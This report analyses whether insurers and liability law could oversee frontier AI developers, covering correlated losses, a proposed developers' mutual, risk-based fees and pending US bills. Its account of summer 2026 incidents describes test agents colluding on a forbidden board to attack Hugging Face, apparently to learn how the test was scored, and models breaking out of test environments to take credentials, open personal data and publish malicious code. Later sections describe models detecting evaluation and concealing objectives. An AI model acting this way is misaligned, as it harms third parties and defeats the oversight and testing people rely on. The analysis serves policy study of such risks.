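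Losses from AI can also hit many clients at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which can pass a whole run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. That example involves a single factory, but a developer sells the same model to a very large number of businesses, so a flaw in the model affects all of them.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing 1 million dollars through a faulty AI system. It expects to pay 10 million dollars a year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer will get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so it is fairly safe holding 20 million dollars. If all the firms use one model that fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but 1 billion dollars about once a century. The expected yearly loss is the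 same, but the insurer now needs fifty times as much money to cover its claims.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. If each client's yearly loss has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) of *σ*, and the correlation between any two clients' losses is *ρ*, then the average loss per client across *n* clients has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

If losses are uncorrelated across 1,000 clients, the standard deviation of the average loss per client is about 3% of *σ*, the standard deviation of a single client's loss, and it keeps falling as the insurer adds clients. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 23% of *σ* at 1,000 clients and still 22% at a million, so selling more policies barely reduces it. Insurers can limit how much cover they sell to users of any one model, as cyber insurers limit their total cover, but clients may not know which model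 their software suppliers use.

The largest losses would also exceed what an insurer could pay, whatever premium it charged. A trillion-dollar claim would bankrupt it, so it too would be judgment-proof. Its shareholders would lose the same amount whether the harm came to $100 billion or $10 trillion, so they would gain nothing from precautions that only made the larger disaster less likely.

Human extinction is the extreme case, since no one would be left to make or pay a claim. An insurer could sell extinction insurance at any price without losing money, so competition would push the premium towards zero however great the danger. Insurers stand to lose money only in disasters that people survive, so they have a financial reason to reduce the risk of extinction only where the same precautions also prevent those smaller disasters.

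### The break-ins of summer 2026

Nuclear analysts had few meltdowns to learn from, so they studied near misses. In 2026, AI developers began to provide near misses to study as well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another were communicating on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

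Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September, also during hacking tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

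Models from Meta and Google also got into real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Within a few months, four leading developers failed to keep their tests away from other people's computers, so an insurer should not take a developer's word that a test is isolated. It could send an engineer to try to reach the internet from inside the test, which is a fairly cheap inspection, and refuse cover until the developer had closed any gap. Like a boiler inspector rejecting a thin plate, the insurer would not need to estimate how often such a defect leads to disaster.

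The Hugging Face attack is also direct evidence that the agents' actions were correlated. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. Instead, 700 did, so they were plainly reacting to the same circumstances and to each other. An insurer would need policy wording that treats all their actions as one accident. Otherwise, a court might make it pay the policy limit many times over, which the nuclear pools also feared.

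Estimating a probability from the break-ins is much harder because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran. Four break-ins in 400 tests would be a rate 1,000 times higher than four in 400,000. Disclosure also depends on the developer, and one that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a simple count could penalise the more careful company.

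NRC staff could judge how serious a reactor incident was because engineers knew which pumps and valves still stood between it and a meltdown, and roughly how often each one failed. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps from a stolen password to a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has four such break-ins a year, and a disaster would cost 10 billion dollars. The expected loss is 40 million dollars a year if one break-in in 1,000 leads to disaster, but 40,000 dollars if one in a million does, and the incidents themselves do not rule out either rate.

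The conditions were unusual, too. The developers had asked the models to hack, and Anthropic's models had been told that nothing around them was real. Customers mostly use models for other work. But a hostile user would also ask a model to hack, and might lie to it about what was real.

"Near miss" also understates what happened to the companies that were broken into. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), so the attack may cost OpenAI or its insurers money. Even then, the amount would reflect only the cost of a break-in that did limited damage.

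### What an underwriter can learn from evaluations

Trout thinks people overstate the importance of the missing loss data, because every new risk lacks it at first and AI systems are far easier to study than reactors were. Testers can put a model through the same dangerous situation a thousand times in an afternoon, a practice called red-teaming, whereas no one could repeatedly melt down a reactor to see what happened.

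An insurer would need centuries of accident records to tell a safer chemical plant from a more dangerous one, but a hundred test runs would be enough to distinguish a model that leaves its sandbox 39% of the time from one that does so 3% of the time. Developers can also repeat the tests for each new model, so the evidence need not go out of date as claims data does.

Tests of capability and tests of behaviour are not equally reliable. If a model designs a working cyberattack in a test, the insurer knows it can do so and learns something about how large a loss could be. If the model fails, it may still be able to design one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A behavioural test measures what the model tends to do, and the result is useful to an insurer only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

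It has become doubtful that testing an AI model shows how it will behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 to see whether it behaved as its developer intended. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test. A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than it otherwise would, just as a factory owner who knows when the boiler inspector is coming can take the extra weights off the safety valve that morning.

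Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials and the model never misbehaves. If all the trials count, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below 0.3%. If the model wrote in 960 of the trials that it suspected a test, and the tester excludes those, the remaining 40 can only show that the rate is below about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

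A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. Anthropic's models broke into real systems partly because they believed they were in a simulation where nothing could be harmed. An underwriter therefore cannot simply add a margin to every test result, because a test may overstate or understate the risk.

This evidence may get worse. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline", Nolan reported. It also warned that AI systems could come to work too fast for human reviewers to check, according to Mills. An insurer relying on the developer's own tests would face the same problems and have trouble telling a safer model from one that had become better at passing them.

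### Forecasts, scenarios and the price of a policy

Some people in the AI industry have publicly estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* cites an Anthropic researcher who put it above 10%. The article presents a mock list of warnings for investors but does not estimate a price.

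An underwriter could not use these figures to set a premium. They have no time frame. If Amodei's range refers to the next ten years and the risk is spread evenly, the chance is about 1% to 3% a year, but over fifty years it is 0.2% to 0.6% a year. The figures also concern the one event that no policy could pay for. An insurer would want separate forecasts for losses of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion dollars, each with a time frame and preferably from forecasters whose earlier predictions had been checked.

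Scenario models avoid part of the problem, because an insurer can use them to estimate how much it might lose without estimating how likely the loss is. Suppose 5,000 of its clients depend on the same AI model, and each has a policy with a limit of 2 million dollars. If attackers used a flaw in the model to get into every client's systems, the insurer could owe 10 billion dollars. If it has only 1 billion in capital, it is selling too much cover, whether the chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. The insurer would also have to count every ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI. Trout favours such exercises, which a federal programme already requires for terrorism.

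No insurer seems to have published a price for covering an AI catastrophe, so outsiders cannot infer an accident rate from the premium the way Denenberg and Wood did for reactors.

Trout argues that a crude price would still be useful. Cyber insurers have kept their losses under control even though they base premiums largely on a client's size and sector. Such premiums rise as the client grows, which makes a risky business more expensive to expand. An AI developer could likewise pay according to how widely people use its models. However, cyber insurers had thousands of claims to set their overall price level from. An insurer of AI catastrophes might set that level a thousand times too high or too low and not find out for decades.

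The premium might also be too small to influence a developer's decisions. In the example of the four break-ins, the more alarming assumption gave an expected loss of 40 million dollars a year on a 10 billion dollar disaster. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 16.8 billion dollars, or about 180 million a day. An annual premium of 40 million would be less than six hours' revenue, so even halving it would hardly persuade the company to delay a new model by a week. An insurer that wanted such a delay would have to make it a condition of the cover.

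## Proposals for insurers to oversee frontier AI developers

An insurer can impose a delay, or any other condition, only on a developer that needs its cover. Frontier AI developers do not have to insure against catastrophes, so they could turn down a policy if they disliked its conditions. The most detailed proposal for changing this comes from Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up. Trout's 2025 article says that the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported.

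Anat Lior's 2021 law review article, *Insuring AI*, had already discussed insurance as a way to regulate AI. Trout cites it for the argument that insurance helps small companies compete, because they cannot spread their own risks as large ones can. Trout's proposal concerns only the largest developers and the worst accidents.

### A duty to insure against catastrophes

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

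| | Mandate Trout rejects | Mandate Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes only |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million, with many exclusions | $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no captives |

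Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for the business, set rough prices and adjust them as claims come in. Google and Microsoft would use their captive insurers. No insurer would have enough at stake in a catastrophe to hire staff to study the risk.

The narrow mandate requires more cover than insurers want to sell. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. The market would probably fail much above $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. An insurer charging 10% would break even if it paid out the full limit once every ten years, so much of the premium is presumably a charge for uncertainty and tied-up capital, as in early nuclear insurance.

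Insurers have recently been moving away from AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that insurers' car insurance business could shrink and that cover for AI agents could grow, which may bring some insurers back.

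Trout wants the government to use the shortage to prompt the creation of a new insurer. The developers could form a mutual. If they did not, the authorities could make insurance companies cover them through a compulsory pool called a joint underwriting association. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do somewhat less to prevent losses, so the threat of one would give developers a reason to form a mutual.

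The proposal works best with a change in liability law. Trout would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers would also be exclusively liable, so that victims could not sue anyone else. If a bank's AI agent brought down a payment network, the developer alone would owe the damages. Insurers could then commit their capital to one policy instead of covering the developer, the bank and their suppliers for the same accident.

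### How the mutual would work

The members would be the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law, shields insurers from much of antitrust law, so Trout thinks rivals could coordinate on safety through the mutual. They could not use it to shut out another developer arbitrarily.

A mutual with four members could get to know each company well, but it would spread risk poorly. If each member paid $100 million a year, the mutual would need five years of premiums to cover one $2 billion claim, even if it had no expenses. Until then it would need founding capital, reinsurance, or retrospective premiums like NEIL's. If it had no reserves, a $2 billion claim would cost each member $500 million. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay that itself. The mutual would therefore be useful mainly for giving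 each developer a financial interest in the others' safety and a way to act on it.

The policy would have to cover accidents that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, a chemical or biological attack, and widespread breakdowns caused by AI agents. Two billion dollars is a fifth of what the NotPetya cyberattack cost, and a tiny fraction of what a pandemic could cost. Suppose a filter that stops a model from helping to design viruses lowers the yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000. The filter prevents an expected $1.6 billion of harm a year but reduces the mutual's expected losses by only $200,000 a year.

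Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability, which helped insurers enter the market. Trout notes that a cap would also make AI cover cheaper, and expects it to do little harm if it is high enough, because beyond some level of damage, greater liability would hardly make anyone more careful. This is plausible for precautions that prevent small accidents as well as large ones, such as keeping test models off the internet, but much less so for the virus filter, whose value lies mostly in preventing the largest accidents. Without a cap, a developer would still owe any damages above $2 billion, so it would have reason to be careful up to the point where damages exhausted its assets.

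Each member of the mutual would pay according to its risk and the scale of its activities. Nuclear insurers can inspect the same reactor for forty years, and what they learn about it stays useful. AI developers replace their best models within months, so the mutual's findings would stay useful longer if it rated the company on how it isolates its tests, who can halt a training run, and how it responds to incidents. The mutual would also have to test each new model. Trout points to cyber insurers, some of which now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

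Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual to work as inspectors, as nuclear operators do, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. But nuclear operators could be frank with each other partly because they mostly sold electricity in different regions. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic might learn how to build a better product for OpenAI. The mutual would probably need to hire permanent inspectors under strict confidentiality rules, or use outside firms.

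*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which may soon give auditing firms more experience. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has less reason to be strict than an inspector whose employer would lose $2 billion.

After an accident, the mutual would pay the victims and have experts from the industry examine what went wrong. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, list this review among the mutual's tasks, along with enforcing standards and pooling safety research. They argue that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation. (Kvist and Dattani founded the company that Trout works for, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might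 be the key to making AI secure*.)

Under the negligence rule, the mutual might avoid putting such a review in writing, as sometimes happens in cyber insurance, because victims could use the document in court. Strict liability would remove most of that motive, since the developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been.

A nuclear operator has to listen to its insurer because a federal agency requires it to be insured and can close the plant. AI developers have no regulator with comparable legal powers. Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration already approves models before release in practice. In July, the administration was considering an independent body to vet them, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Unless some agency could stop an uninsured developer from training or releasing models, the mutual's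 threat to withdraw cover would have little force.

### Disasters too large to insure

No mutual could pay for a disaster that caused trillions of dollars of harm. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government insure developers against such disasters and charge a fee for each large training run. The government once promised similar support to nuclear operators, but it charged them a fixed rate per unit of reactor power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a reactor of the same size.

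The AI fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of current methods, and on experts' estimates of the risk. If the experts thought a training run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 million. If they put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion, which might persuade a developer to postpone the run.

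The experts would include the developers themselves, who know most about their models but would pay less if everyone thought the risk was low. Trout would therefore use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer then earns a score of

log(actual share / predicted share).

If 30% of the experts choose "1 in 1,000" and they had predicted, on average, that 20% would, that answer scores log(1.5), or about 0.41. If only 10% choose an answer that they had predicted 20% would choose, it scores −0.69. In theory, experts who believe that enough of the others are honest will earn most by being honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

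This method rewards experts for revealing their beliefs, but it cannot make those beliefs accurate. The nuclear experts of the 1950s may have been sincere, yet their estimates of the same accident differed by a factor of 10,000. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help to pay for safety research, which each developer has reason to leave to its rivals. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, concedes that liability alone cannot solve this problem. Trout would have the government add to developers' contributions so that each project receives

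(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²,

where *c₁*, *c₂* and so on are the amounts that the developers give. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets no public money. A developer therefore gains by supporting research that its rivals also find useful.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would rely on the courts instead. In a 2024 article, he proposed that they award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* justifies these damages by citing the judgment-proof problem, which insurance cannot solve when the harm exceeds any plausible policy.

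Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. Punitive damages of $100 million would charge the developer for that risk while it could still pay. But if the court put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the award would be $1 billion, and at 1 in a million it would be $1 million.

Trout expects courts' estimates to vary about as widely as this, and doubts that developers could tell clearly from them which risks to reduce. Some disasters may also happen without smaller accidents beforehand as a warning. Such large awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and insurers would play little part in states that forbid insurance for punitive damages.

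### The lessons of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. Companies need not report many AI incidents, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model wrote the malicious code. Brokers and clients will press insurers to keep their assessments quick. There is also little agreement on how to make AI safe, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing.

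A compulsory mutual would weaken the pressure for quick assessments, since a developer could not switch to a more lenient insurer. It would also learn of its members' incidents if they had to report them, but it would not know which safeguards work. Trout replies that insurers can still require basic protections, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer might require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Those defences would prevent some losses, but they would not protect against a model that conceals its objectives.

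Both sides acknowledge that a government agency would lack the same knowledge. Schwarcz and Wolff would first require companies to report incidents and safeguards. They think the United States lost twenty years of data on cyberattacks by leaving its collection to insurers. Trout also supports reporting laws, so the dispute is mainly about how much an insurer could do with the information.

### Small premiums and powerful members

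If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue. A 25% discount for the safest developer would save $50 million, less than seven hours of that revenue. Releasing a profitable model a few weeks earlier could easily be worth more than the discount.

The mutual would therefore have to rely mainly on conditions. If the law barred uninsured developers from selling their models, a company like Anthropic would lose about $180 million each day it went without cover. The mutual might find it hard to impose such a severe penalty, especially on one of its owners. It could threaten smaller penalties if it could suspend cover for one model or one kind of experiment, as NEIL can for a single turbine.

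Trout argues that the mutual would be independent because no single developer would control its board. But the members could all want the same weak rule. If the board proposed a three-month safety review before each release, the members might all vote against it because the delay would lose each of them some income.

They might also vote for it, because a developer that waits does not lose customers to its rivals if they wait too. The mutual could then slow a race that no member could safely leave on its own. This would work less well if developers outside the mutual, such as those in China, caught up in the meantime.

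The owners of a joint underwriting association would lose money from an accident and gain nothing from an early release. Trout ranks it below a mutual, partly because mutuals have a better record of preventing losses. But mutuals built that record largely with members such as mill owners and electric utilities, which had less reason to race each other, so the ranking may not hold for a mutual of three or four AI companies.

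### Lobbying and public regulation

An insurer can reduce its claims by persuading legislators to weaken liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These answers are less reassuring for AI because the insurer's owners would be some of the world's richest companies and would also want weak liability laws.

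Trout also warns that a single insurer for the whole industry would have a reason to discourage better safeguards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with common practice in its trade. If one developer adopted a better safeguard, the others would look careless without it, and the insurer might have to pay more claims. Strict liability would largely remove this reason as well.

Private oversight might also lead politicians to think that public regulation is unnecessary. Trout acknowledges this risk but argues that private oversight and public regulation can support each other. In his view, insurers can try out a rule before the government adopts it, and the threat of government action can keep private standards high. British boiler insurers are a warning, since they opposed public inspection and helped delay it. Nuclear insurers are a better precedent, but they worked alongside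 a strong public regulator.

### What American law makes developers pay for

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If victims of a $1 billion accident had a 20% chance of winning in court, preventing it would be worth $200 million to the developer's insurer and $1 billion to society. This is why the Institute for Law & AI's comments in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) say that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

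*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration favours existing liability law over new safety rules, but that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful its developer must be. The developer can blame the user who gave the agent its instructions. Software companies also disclaim liability in their contracts with customers, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes. These contracts do not bind people outside them, who would be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

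In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm their models cause. The state's 2025 law instead requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A penalty that small gives developers and insurers little reason to act.

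Several proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law.

- In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
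- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's rule comes closest to the clear liability Trout wants. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, as several did in the summer of 2026, the developer could not escape liability by saying it never intended the attack. A terrorist using a model to design a virus would be a harder case, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

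The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. This would supply the public regulator that AI insurance lacks. Its sponsors plan civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers will probably have replaced their current models by then.

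Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act with two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Their comparison covers testing, safety standards, powers to block models and, for the SAFE AI Act, liability, but mentions no duty to buy insurance. Without that duty, a developer facing liability could rely on its own money or a captive insurer, and no outside insurer would have a reason to inspect it.
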